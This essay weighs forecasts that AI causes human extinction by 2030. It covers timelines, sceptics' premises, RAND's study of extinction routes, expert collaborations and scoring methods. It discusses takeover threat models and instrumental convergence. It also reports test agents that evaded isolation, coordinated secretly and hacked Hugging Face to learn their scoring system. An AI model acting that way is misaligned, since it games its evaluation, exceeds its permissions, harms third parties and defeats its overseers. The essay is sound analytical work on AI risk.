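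Others are less convinced. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the short timelines depend too heavily on benchmark tests, where a computer can mark each task as a success or a failure. He points to data from OpenAI and Google about messier real work inside the companies. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than the AI 2027 scenario or METR's trend would predict. This is a good reason to distrust a simple extension of the trend, but it is weaker evidence against METR's estimate, because that estimate concerned Anthropic, which Naam says hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's.

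The LEAP panel expected AGI to take much longer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of their labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, that expert gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying these by 80% gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Lifland's group gives a similar system roughly even odds of arriving before 2028. The panel answered in April and May, six months before METR's report, and some members may have changed their minds since.

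80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five kinds of expert forecast and found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable. So anyone forecasting whether AI will cause extinction by 2030 has to choose an estimate of when AGI will arrive from a very wide range.

LEAP's conditional forecasts for a catastrophe by 2030 (1% with rapid progress, 0.08% with slow) give an idea of how much that choice matters. The panel's overall 0.3% implies a weight of only about a quarter for rapid progress. A person who shares the panel's view of the danger but has much shorter timelines might give it 90%:

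$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 0.08\% \approx 0.9\%$$

Assuming very short timelines instead of fairly long ones triples the estimate but still leaves it below 1%. The panel's 1% may be a little low here, because rapid AI that arrives in 2027 has three more years to cause a catastrophe than AI that arrives in 2030.

Timing makes a bigger difference to the superforecasters' 2022 forecasts because they gave AGI by 2030 such a small chance. If a superforecaster raised that chance from 1% to 50% and kept the risk of extinction if AGI arrives at 0.01%, the chance of extinction by 2030 would rise from one in a million to one in 20,000. It would be one in 400 with the 0.5% risk implied by their forecasts for 2100, which give AI much more time to act.

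In their 35–65% forecast, Lifland and colleagues also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, though they urge the companies to slow it. Anyone who thinks a slowdown is likely would assign a lower probability to that timing.

### The same date, four years later

"By 2030" covered more than eight years in a forecast made in October 2022, but a little over four in one made in September 2026. If the yearly risk was constant, about half the original risk would have passed by the later date, and a forecaster who had learned nothing new should have cut the estimate by about half. If the yearly risk was rising steeply, the estimate should have stayed about the same, because hardly any of the original risk would have passed.

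That makes it hard to tell whether opinions have changed. LEAP's 0.3% for a catastrophe by 2030 is almost the same as the 0.35% from the tournament's AI experts, but it covers little more than half as much time, so the average yearly risk is about 50% higher. The two forecasts agree if the tournament's experts expected nearly all the risk to come after 2026. If they thought it was spread evenly, LEAP's experts are more worried about the years to 2030 than the tournament's experts were.

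The forecasters of 2026 also know how AI developed after 2022. The superforecasters of 2022 gave AGI a 20.5% chance by 2050. In LEAP, the median superforecaster gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it comes, expected it by 2047, which implies about a 40% chance by that year. The definitions differ, as do many of the people, but developments since ChatGPT probably explain some of the increase. Quoting "one in a million by 2030" as what superforecasters think now assumes that none of this changed their view of extinction. Nobody has published a newer figure from them for that question, so people still quote the old one.

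### Forecasts without a date

Two versions of AI Impacts' question about extinction or disempowerment have no time horizon. A person's answer to an undated question is only an upper limit on their answer for any given date. A researcher who answers 10% could put the probability by 2030 at 0.001% or at 9%.

An undated question also has no limit on how far the risk can accumulate. If the yearly risk stays constant at any level above zero, the cumulative probability eventually approaches 100%. At the superforecasters' average of about 0.005% a year, it would pass 50% after roughly 14,000 years. Somebody who answers 10% must therefore either believe that the danger from AI will fade, perhaps because people learn to build it safely, or have an unstated time horizon in mind. Many respondents were probably thinking of their own or their children's lifetimes, but we can't tell from their answers.

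Different end dates can also make two forecasts look further apart than they are. In the Irish Times column, the philosopher Carissa Véliz compares an estimate by nine forecasters, who gave a 30.5% chance that an AI catastrophe kills most of humanity by 2200, with the tournament's 2.1% for an AI catastrophe by 2100. She concludes that predictions vary so widely because we are clueless. If the annual risk is constant, 30.5% by 2200 is about 15% by 2100, so the extra century could account for about half of the higher figure. Véliz is right that the forecasts disagree, since 15% is still about seven times the tournament's figure, even though the nine forecasters were considering a much deadlier event.

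### From 2030 to 2050

A forecaster can be right that AI will not cause human extinction by 2030 and still expect it to do so later. The superforecasters' median estimate of the risk is 300 times as high for 2050 as for 2030, and the AI experts' is 55 times as high. Someone who thinks the rate of risk doubles every year, and that the total risk reaches 10% by September 2036, would put humanity's chance of surviving through 2030 at 99.8%. If the doubling continued, the same person would put the chance of extinction by the end of 2040 at nearly 90%. Few people hold exactly this view, and the rate would surely level off at some point, but the example shows that a forecast for 2030 puts little limit on the risk in the following decade.

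The moment that decides the outcome could also come well before the deaths. Zvi Mowshowitz lists several things people mean by "timelines", including when AI gains a certain capability, when human decisions no longer matter, when AI visibly takes over, and when everyone is dead. Lifland wrote in November that he was very worried humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon complained that some people use such phrases as a euphemism for extinction and others for a gradual loss of power.

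If AI systems took control in 2029 and everyone died in 2034, a forecast of no extinction by 2030 would be correct even though the last chance to prevent extinction had passed in 2029. Someone who wants to know how long governments have to act needs a forecast of when AI might take control. 2030 is also too early a date for a 30-year-old thinking about a pension, who would need the money from about the 2060s onwards.

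## The arguments that AI will not cause extinction by 2030

Gary Marcus made most of the case for a low near-term risk in one long sentence of his September essay. He doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over the world, "at least not at present nor anytime soon". He also doesn't think they are superintelligent yet, though he presumes they eventually will be. Anyone who set aside both points would still have to explain why nobody unplugs the machines and how a superintelligence that wanted everyone dead would kill every last person.

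Other sceptics rely on much the same four premises, with different emphasis:

1. AI will not be capable enough by 2030.
2. It will not have, or act on, a motive to kill everyone.
3. Killing every human is physically very hard.
4. People would notice and respond first.

Extinction by 2030 requires all four premises to fail, so a sceptic can give it a very low probability without being sure of any single one. But a premise that holds for 2030 may fail by 2050.

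### Capability

The psychologist Steven Pinker has defended a version of the capability premise that would hold at any date. In an open letter to the blogger Scott Alexander, he objected to treating intelligence as an amount of power that one can extrapolate from animals to people and then to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

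Alexander answered in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and AI will at some point overtake people. He thinks he can say this without a theory of intelligence. He also accuses Pinker of having doubted further progress at every stage since 2019, though Alexander was angry when he wrote the letter and his account of Pinker's record may not be entirely generous. Pinker returned to the subject in November, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

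Alexander answers the claim that AI can never surpass people well. The answer is much weaker against the claim that AI won't be dangerous enough to cause extinction by 2030, because it gives no date, only "at some point."

The argument that AI could cause extinction soon needs evidence about how fast AI will improve. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which states the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the board game Go as evidence. Within a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. If other abilities follow that pattern, AI will spend very little time at the human level.

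Pinker's point about experiments is a reasonable reply. A Go program has the complete rules and can practise against itself at computer speed. No one has a complete set of rules for human immune systems, or for how governments behave in a crisis, so an AI system might have to run slow experiments in the real world to master them. Those experiments wouldn't hold it back for ever, but they could take more than four years.

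The events of 2026 have weakened this premise more than the other three. Lifland's group now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. For someone who thinks sufficiently capable AI is as likely as not to arrive before 2030, this premise only halves the estimated risk. A forecast as low as one in a million would have to rest mainly on the other three premises.

### Motive

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. They define intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in Reason, objects that this definition assumes the conclusion. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict how long a journey will take but can't drive the car. Steering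 also requires feedback, memory, a way to act on the world, and persistent goals.

This is a fairly good description of a chatbot that answers a question and then stops. It fits AI agents much less well, because developers build them to work towards an assigned goal with tools, feedback and some form of memory.

An AI agent could be dangerous without hating people. According to the instrumental convergence hypothesis, agents with very different goals tend to pursue the same things along the way, such as resources, their own survival and freedom from interference. People use resources and can switch machines off, so a sufficiently powerful agent might have reason to get rid of them, whatever its ultimate goal. Bensinger and colleagues think superintelligent systems are very likely to pursue goals and very likely to pursue the wrong ones.

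A human could also supply the motive. In September, Axios described two broad paths to disaster, loss of control and people using AI as a weapon. In the second, the AI needs no motive of its own. But hardly anybody wants to kill every human, including themselves. A government that uses AI to win a war wants its own side to survive, so misuse explains how millions might die much better than it explains how everyone might.

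The best-known recent evidence about what AI agents will do in pursuit of a goal comes from July 2026, when agents whose hacking skills OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and extracted information from its database. The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) says this happened because OpenAI had deliberately disabled guardrails that would have prevented it. METR investigated the attack and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to find out how the test's scoring system worked.

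Hundreds of agents worked together for days and attacked a real company to learn more about how a test would score them, which is strong evidence against the idea that AI systems merely predict. The incident is also an example of what MIRI worries about, an AI pursuing an ordinary goal by means its developer didn't want.

It doesn't show that any agent wanted to kill people or had a goal that killing them would serve. Learning how a scoring system works is a limited aim, and an agent that has achieved it has no further reason to attack anyone. A motive for causing extinction would have to be open-ended enough to justify a long campaign against all of humanity.

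Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, objects to descriptions of "rogue agents" that scheme and escape from their cages. She blames "the humans who failed at engineering safe testing conditions", as quoted by the Los Angeles Times columnist. She may well be right, but that doesn't make the next failure less likely, and careless engineering is one way a more dangerous system could get loose. We would expect incidents like this one whether AI agents are hard to control or are easy to control but companies test them badly, so this one is weak evidence for choosing between those views.

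Marcus's doubts about motive apply to the near term, but there is no particular reason for motives to change in 2030. This premise will become stronger over time if researchers learn to give AI systems reliably harmless goals. Otherwise, it will weaken as people give agents longer tasks and more freedom.

### The difficulty of killing everyone

Michael Vermeer, who studies security risks at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to assess whether AI could cause human extinction. They set motive aside and asked only whether an AI that tried to kill everyone could succeed. In May 2025, Vermeer explained in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because they thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed.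 They then tried to disprove this by examining three routes to extinction.

**Nuclear weapons.** The team doesn't think AI could eliminate humanity with nuclear weapons, even if it could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. There are too few to target everyone directly or irradiate all the usable farmland. Explosions over the areas with the most to burn would still produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. The war would be catastrophic, but some people would most likely survive.

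Pathogens are a more plausible route to extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. To get below the 2022 tournament's threshold of 5,000, a disease would have to kill all but one person in 1.6 million. Vermeer's team nevertheless concluded that somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens with close to 100% lethality. The main obstacle would then be infecting everyone, since some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening.

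Ordinary climate change wouldn't cause human extinction, even if AI accelerated it, because people could move to the places that remained habitable. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. An AI that got factories to produce enough of them, and hid this from international monitors, could in principle make the whole planet too hot for people.

So the team could not rule out extinction by pathogens or by deliberate heating of the climate. Vermeer's overall verdict is that it would be very hard for AI to kill us all, though not completely impossible. (The Los Angeles Times columnist reports that the researchers acknowledged they couldn't rule extinction out "but they thought they probably should", which makes the finding sound more reassuring than Vermeer does.)

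The team also worked out what an AI would need for any such plan. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running without human support. An AI that killed the people who run power stations and make computer chips would soon stop working unless machines could replace them, and it would still have to find scattered survivors.

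The Existential Risk Observatory objected to RAND's whole approach in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argued that whoever already controls a population can easily kill it, even with simple technology, as past genocides have shown. It added that an AI that had taken control would not need to hurry, because it might have billions of years to carry out its plan.

An AI that took control could pursue survivors for centuries, which is a powerful objection to the idea that humanity is safe because it is large and dispersed. An isolated island community might survive a pandemic, but probably not such a long pursuit by machines that run the rest of the world. The objection has very little force against a forecast for 2030, though, because the AI would have only about four years to become capable, take control and kill everyone.

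A better objection for the short term is that RAND examined three known dangers, and a superintelligence might invent another. Vermeer mentions that some people expect it to use nanotechnology. A chess player facing a grandmaster can't say which moves will beat them but should still expect to lose. Marcus is unimpressed by arguments of this kind, and says that those who imagine a war between humans and machines know nothing about how wars work. He calls the part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book that describes how AI would kill everyone weak and unconvincing, though it is the best attempt he knows of. A year earlier, in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, he summed up his view of the book as "Don't panic. Don't dismiss."

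As the chess comparison shows, AI isn't necessarily safe just because nobody can describe how it would cause extinction. But we know that a grandmaster can win at chess, and in how many moves, because it has happened many times. Nobody knows whether any intelligence could kill eight billion people within four years using existing factories and laboratories. Someone who forecasts extinction by 2030 therefore seems to have a greater burden to explain how it would happen than someone who forecasts it without giving a date.

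According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of the same book, AI safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to dominate the world, but whether humanity would then go extinct is more controversial among them.

### Noticing and responding

The computer scientist Moshe Vardi considers human extinction from AI very unlikely, though he doesn't rule it out. In *AI Will Take Our Jobs But SPARE Our Lives*, he told the podcaster Liron Shapira that people would have to be "incredible idiots" to let technology reach the point where it decided to do away with them. Vardi also signed the 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

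The routes to extinction that RAND studied give this premise some support. Producing gases on a planetary scale or spreading several new diseases would take a lot of equipment and help, and every additional factory or accomplice gives people another chance to notice. If killing everyone is harder, it probably also takes longer, which gives people more time to respond.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how quickly people noticed one real attack. AI agents carried it out from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. A week's delay might not matter if the danger grows over years, but it could matter a great deal if the agents had released something that spreads. An AI with better judgement and a reason to hide would presumably be harder to catch.

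People may also notice a danger and do too little about it. The Los Angeles Times columnist cites researchers who argue that humans can control AI systems "if they bother to do so", but also thinks several of this year's hacks happened because managers left the systems unattended. If people can control AI but often don't bother, the ability is not much protection by itself.

Bensinger and colleagues at MIRI write that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe, but also that AI's progress has caught governments unprepared. They therefore disagree with Vardi mostly about how sensibly people will act. A low forecast may already assume a sensible response, and if so, it isn't a reason to forgo that response.

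According to a review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman AI exists. Some of LEAP's panellists expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting, but if there are none, people may have nothing to respond to until it's too late.

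### What changes after 2030

If all four premises have to fail before AI can cause extinction, the probability of extinction by a given date is roughly

$$P(\text{capable}) \times P(\text{tries} \mid \text{capable}) \times P(\text{can finish in time} \mid \text{tries}) \times P(\text{nobody stops it} \mid \text{all of these})$$

The figures below are invented. They are for a forecaster whose view of AI's motives and human competence is the same for both dates.

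| | By the end of 2030 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI is capable enough | 50% | 95% |
| It tries to kill everyone, if capable | 20% | 20% |
| It could finish by the date, if it tries | 5% | 50% |
| Nobody stops it, given all of that | 50% | 50% |
| Extinction | 0.25% | 4.75% |

The result for 2100 is 19 times as high, although this forecaster doesn't expect AI to become more hostile or people to become more careless. Almost all of the difference comes from AI having more time to finish killing everyone, because the forecaster already thinks capable AI is fairly likely by 2030.

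Doubts about whether AI will be capable enough, and whether it would have enough time to kill everyone, depend most on the 2030 date. RAND's finding about nuclear weapons should hold as long as the world's arsenals stay near their present size. Isolated communities make extinction from a pandemic less likely, but this protection is more temporary if an AI survives and can keep looking for them.

Calculations of this kind can mislead, because almost any event looks unlikely if you divide it into enough steps and multiply their probabilities. The steps here are also connected, since an AI capable of killing everyone would also be better at avoiding detection. People who are worried about AI can make the same kind of argument about survival, by listing the steps it depends on. According to a reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its 2023 adversarial collaboration,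 the concerned group's account of its own position began with the point that "non-extinction requires many things to go right".

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

That collaboration is the most thorough attempt so far to find out why informed people disagree about these premises. Rosenberg and colleagues ran it over eight weeks in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by people in the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. Participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and revised their forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

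The main question was whether, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, strictly defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
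| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force that determines the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within a thousand years | 30% | 40% |

After the debate, the concerned group's estimate was still about 170 times the sceptics'. The estimates changed little, and often for reasons other than the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said it was because politicians and the public had started to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. They evidently believed that people respond to warnings and that this reduces the risk.

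Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the groups differed on four points, which are nearly the same as the four premises above: how long it will take AI to go far beyond human abilities, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society will respond.

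### What would change their minds by 2030

The researchers wanted participants to identify cruxes, questions whose answers would change somebody's forecast. A good crux has to be both surprising and reasonably likely to matter. In one of the report's examples, a concerned participant who starts at 25% gives some welcome development a 20% chance. If it happens, the estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, has to equal the starting estimate:

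$$0.2 \times 6.2\% + 0.8 \times 29.7\% = 25\%$$

If it came to anything else, the participant would already have a reason to change the 25%.

One of the best questions participants found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down without human help. The sceptics would become more worried if this happened, since most of them distrusted theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations would affect them. If it didn't happen, the concerned group would be reassured that several more years of progress had passed without this danger appearing. For a typical pair of participants, one from each side, learning the answer could be expected to narrow the gap by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

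The attack on Hugging Face is the sort of real demonstration the sceptics had in mind, but breaking into a company and coordinating on a hidden message board doesn't prove that AI can survive, spread and gather resources independently.

The two groups mostly wanted to know different things. The most useful questions for the concerned participants were about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that harmfully seek power. Questions about the economy and many kinds of AI progress didn't matter much to either group. Each group also expected to learn a lot from whether its own peers changed their minds, perhaps because they trusted those peers to do so only for a good reason.

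The dispute is therefore unlikely to end by 2030. Both groups expect that they could watch the same events for seven years and still disagree about as much as before.

### How much of the dispute is about timing?

The forecasts for the next thousand years were close, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. The question covered extinction caused by AI on purpose, by accident or through misuse. It also covered a 50% fall in population because of misaligned AI, and a fall in average human well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale. The sceptics spread the risk fairly evenly over the millennium, whereas the concerned group put most of it before 2100.

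The two sides may disagree about how dangerous AI is, not only about when the danger will come. The question about the next thousand years covered widespread misery as well as extinction, so a sceptic could put most of the 30% on misery and hardly any on extinction.

For the death of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the two groups' medians were 1% and 32%. Broadening the event this far, with the same end date, reduced the ratio between the groups from about 170 to 32. The thousand-year question reduced it to 1.3, while also covering a still broader list of harms. Timing therefore probably accounts for a large part of the disagreement, but the study doesn't show how large. Separating the effect of timing from that of the broader event would have required forecasts for the same narrow event at both dates.

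The sceptics were just as confident as the concerned group that AI will surpass people at most cognitive work this century, but they expected everything after that to be slow. Some thought AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, or would need people for some tasks for a long time. But their median date for AI becoming the dominant force is 2450, more than three centuries after the date by which they gave a 90% chance of powerful AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute says it can't yet fully explain that gap. Their 0.12% estimate for 2100 therefore assumes that AI's motives, the difficulty of killing everyone and human responses will protect us during decades of living alongside very capable machines. Someone who is reassured about 2030 only because AI won't be capable enough by then can't rely on the sceptics' estimate for the century.

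The concerned group's median participant expected AI to become the dominant force in 2045, well after the deadline in Coxon's post. Someone in this group could put the risk at 20% by 2100 and still think extinction by 2030 very unlikely. These opinions date from 2023, though, and many people in that community have since shortened their timelines.

Rosenberg and colleagues found a more general difference in outlook behind the four premises. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. Those extinctions generally took centuries or longer, so even that comparison suits a distant date better than 2030. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

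One commenter on the institute's summary thought this last difference came partly from the subject, because sceptics can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, while anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory of why it will occur. Another accepted that explanation but didn't think it helped the concerned side, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and this one had failed to persuade people with good forecasting records. That is a fair reason to be cautious about detailed stories of extinction. But the sceptics' belief that the world changes slowly is also a forecast, and they themselves gave a 90% chance to AI that outperforms people at nearly all cognitive work, which would be a very big change.

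Many of the sceptics called their own estimates worryingly high, and few concluded that there is nothing to worry about. One said the policy response should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, since either was far too high.

### Better questions for 2030

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) examined whether some questions are more informative about AI risk than the ones people usually forecast. They asked three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk which events would greatly change their estimate of the risk that AI causes extinction by 2100, and which further events would matter if those happened. The researchers turned the resulting trees of possibilities into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own estimate of the risk.

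Among questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. One of the best was whether AI systems would take away people's basic freedoms on a large scale in some country, for example by keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Another was whether making pathogens that could cause extinction would become feasible. RAND also found the sceptics' case weakest on this point.

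The popular questions were almost uninformative, so "nine times as informative" is less impressive than it sounds. On a scale where 100% is complete certainty about extinction by 2100, the question about basic freedoms scored 3.55% and the best of the popular ones scored 0.28%. The exact scores are also unreliable, because there were only eight forecasters and they gave many of their answers very quickly.

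One of the longer-run questions is whether, by 2050, developers will have to try to disable an AI that cost more than $5 million after it seeks power in ways that include hacking. The answer may already be close to yes. OpenAI's containment of its agents in July 2026 looks a lot like this, although it is debatable whether stopping the agents counts as disabling the AI. The superforecasters gave this question a score of 1.59%, so even a clear yes might not change their extinction estimates much.

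## Whether such forecasts can be checked

Philip Tetlock holds forecasters to account by tying each forecast to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. The columnist Tim Harford, who described the method that way in the Financial Times in September 2026, remarked that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is the death of all humans. If humans die out by the deadline, nobody will be left to score the forecasts, and if they survive, the forecasters' scores will hardly differ.

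### Scores after survival

In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001% among superforecasters and 0.02% among AI experts. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a probability of $p$. The Brier penalty, described earlier, is $p^2$ if humanity survives and $(1-p)^2$ if it doesn't. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, uses the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Its penalty is $-\ln(1-p)$ after survival and $-\ln p$ after extinction.

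| Forecast | Brier penalty, survival | Brier penalty, extinction | Logarithmic penalty, survival | Logarithmic penalty, extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.000000000001 | 0.999998 | 0.000001 | 13.8 |
| 0.02% | 0.00000004 | 0.9996 | 0.0002 | 8.5 |

If humanity survives, the superforecasters will have a better Brier score than the experts, but by only 0.00000004. A forecaster could gain as much by saying 80.00001% instead of 80% for some other event that then happened. If humanity went extinct, the logarithmic score would favor the experts by a wide margin, but no one would be left to calculate it.

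Forecasts can't be scored after extinction, which also undermines the incentive to be honest. A proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts because forecasters expect a worse score for errors in either direction. If they are scored only when humanity survives, answering 0% gets the best score, whatever they believe. A regular user of the forecasting platform Metaculus wrote that people there joked about giving low answers to extinction questions for this reason, and suspected that several of them were serious.

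One can also ask how much survival should change our confidence in each forecaster. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two forecasters shift by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened:

$$\frac{1-0.000001}{1-0.0002} \approx 1.0002$$

Someone who thought the two medians equally likely to be right should, if humanity survives to the forecast date, raise their confidence in the superforecasters' median from 50% to 50.005%. About 15,000 planets like ours would all have to survive before the odds reached 20 to 1 in the superforecasters' favour.

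Larger forecasts are a little easier to test. If Hubinger's risk is constant over his decade, it comes to 4.4% by the end of 2030. Compare him with somebody who said zero:

$$\frac{1-0.044}{1-0} \approx 0.96$$

Even odds would become about 49 to 51. Marcus could fairly say on 1 January 2031 that his prediction had come true, but he would have almost no new evidence that Hubinger's estimate was too high.

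Humanity's survival is strong evidence only against forecasts that gave a high probability of extinction by a near date. If one person had forecast a 90% chance of extinction and another 0%, survival past that date would cut the odds favoring the first forecast over the second by nine-tenths.

### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with other people's judgement. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed it for questions that nobody can settle in time, or at all. It works like this:

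1. The organisers recruit people who have done well on questions with known answers.
2. They divide these people into independent teams.
3. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of the other team.
4. The closer the prediction, the larger the prize.

A forecaster who expects the other team to work hard at being accurate should predict that the team's answer will match the forecaster's own best estimate of the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains this as a Schelling point, an answer that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

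People can also settle on a bad answer. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three agree. They could say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once all three have chosen the same answer, even zero, no one gains by switching alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, they have to do it too to match her answer.

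Karger and his co-authors discuss four other ways the method could fail. A forecaster who thinks the other team is biased may copy the bias. One who has found an obscure but important fact may ignore it, because the other team probably hasn't seen it. Forecasters may also be lazy, or collude with a friend on the other team. Large teams reduce the second problem, because if each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that all of them miss it is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%.

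The researchers tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online, who answered ten questions about subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices at the end of that month. One group could win $100 for coming closest to the real outcomes, and a second for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A control group could win $100 in a random draw. On the main measure of accuracy, the second group did as well as the first, and both did better than the control group. On another measure, which used the full range of each person's forecast, the second group did slightly worse than the first.

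This is good evidence that the prizes make people try harder to be accurate, but much weaker evidence about extinction forecasts. The superforecasters were the most accurate people in the experiment, so anyone who predicted their answers well ended up near the truth, but nobody knows whether a panel's answer about extinction is near the truth.

The paper's mathematical model assumes that each forecaster receives information centred on the right answer, with independent errors that tend to cancel out when the organisers take an average. But if every member of both teams underrates AI by the same amount, they can all be wrong and still agree perfectly and collect the full prize. Karger gave a simpler version of this problem in his 2024 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, saying that if you had to predict what a random person in New York thinks about a complicated subject, you might do best to say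 50%, however much you knew about it.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), argue that methods of this kind would be worth having even if the gains were modest and limited to planning one to five years ahead. This is a reasonable defence, since organisers often have no better way to make people take a long-run question seriously. But doing well at reciprocal scoring only shows that a forecaster can predict what other forecasters will say, and we still need a separate reason to trust those other forecasters.

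### Bets with payment in advance

Someone who bets that the world will end can't collect if they're right. *Betting on bad futures* describes a solution that the economist Garett Jones suggested in 2012, in which that person gets the money first and pays it back, with extra, if the world doesn't end.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet in January 2017. By the terms that Caplan (2017) published, he paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that isn't aligned with human interests has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. The period is almost 13 years, so the yearly return after inflation is

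$$r = 2^{1/13} - 1 \approx 5.5\%$$

Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around" on the Earth's surface, even if AI systems control everything. Under the bet's terms, he also wins if someone deliberately uses an AI they control to end the world, although he probably could not collect.

The probability of the world ending that Yudkowsky's stakes imply depends on how much he discounts future money. If he valued a dollar in 2030 as much as a dollar in 2017, they would imply roughly 50%. But someone who discounts future money by 3% a year would accept the bet at any probability above about 27%, and someone with a discount rate of 5.5% or more would accept it even if they were sure the world would survive.

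Caplan's side of the bet is no more informative. His $100 is worthless if the world ends, wherever he put it, so he only has to compare what the bet and other uses of the money would return if the world survives. He wrote that he saw it mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. In the comments, the economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. Sumner agreed that it might still be useful for two prominent people to put their predictions on record.

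The public bet is a poor guide to what Yudkowsky believed. He explained in the comments that in 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars, one against the Go program AlphaGo winning and one against Donald Trump being elected, while Caplan kept winning his bets. This gave him the idea of using Caplan's luck to save the world. He emphasised that the bet with Caplan didn't necessarily represent a strong view about the probability.

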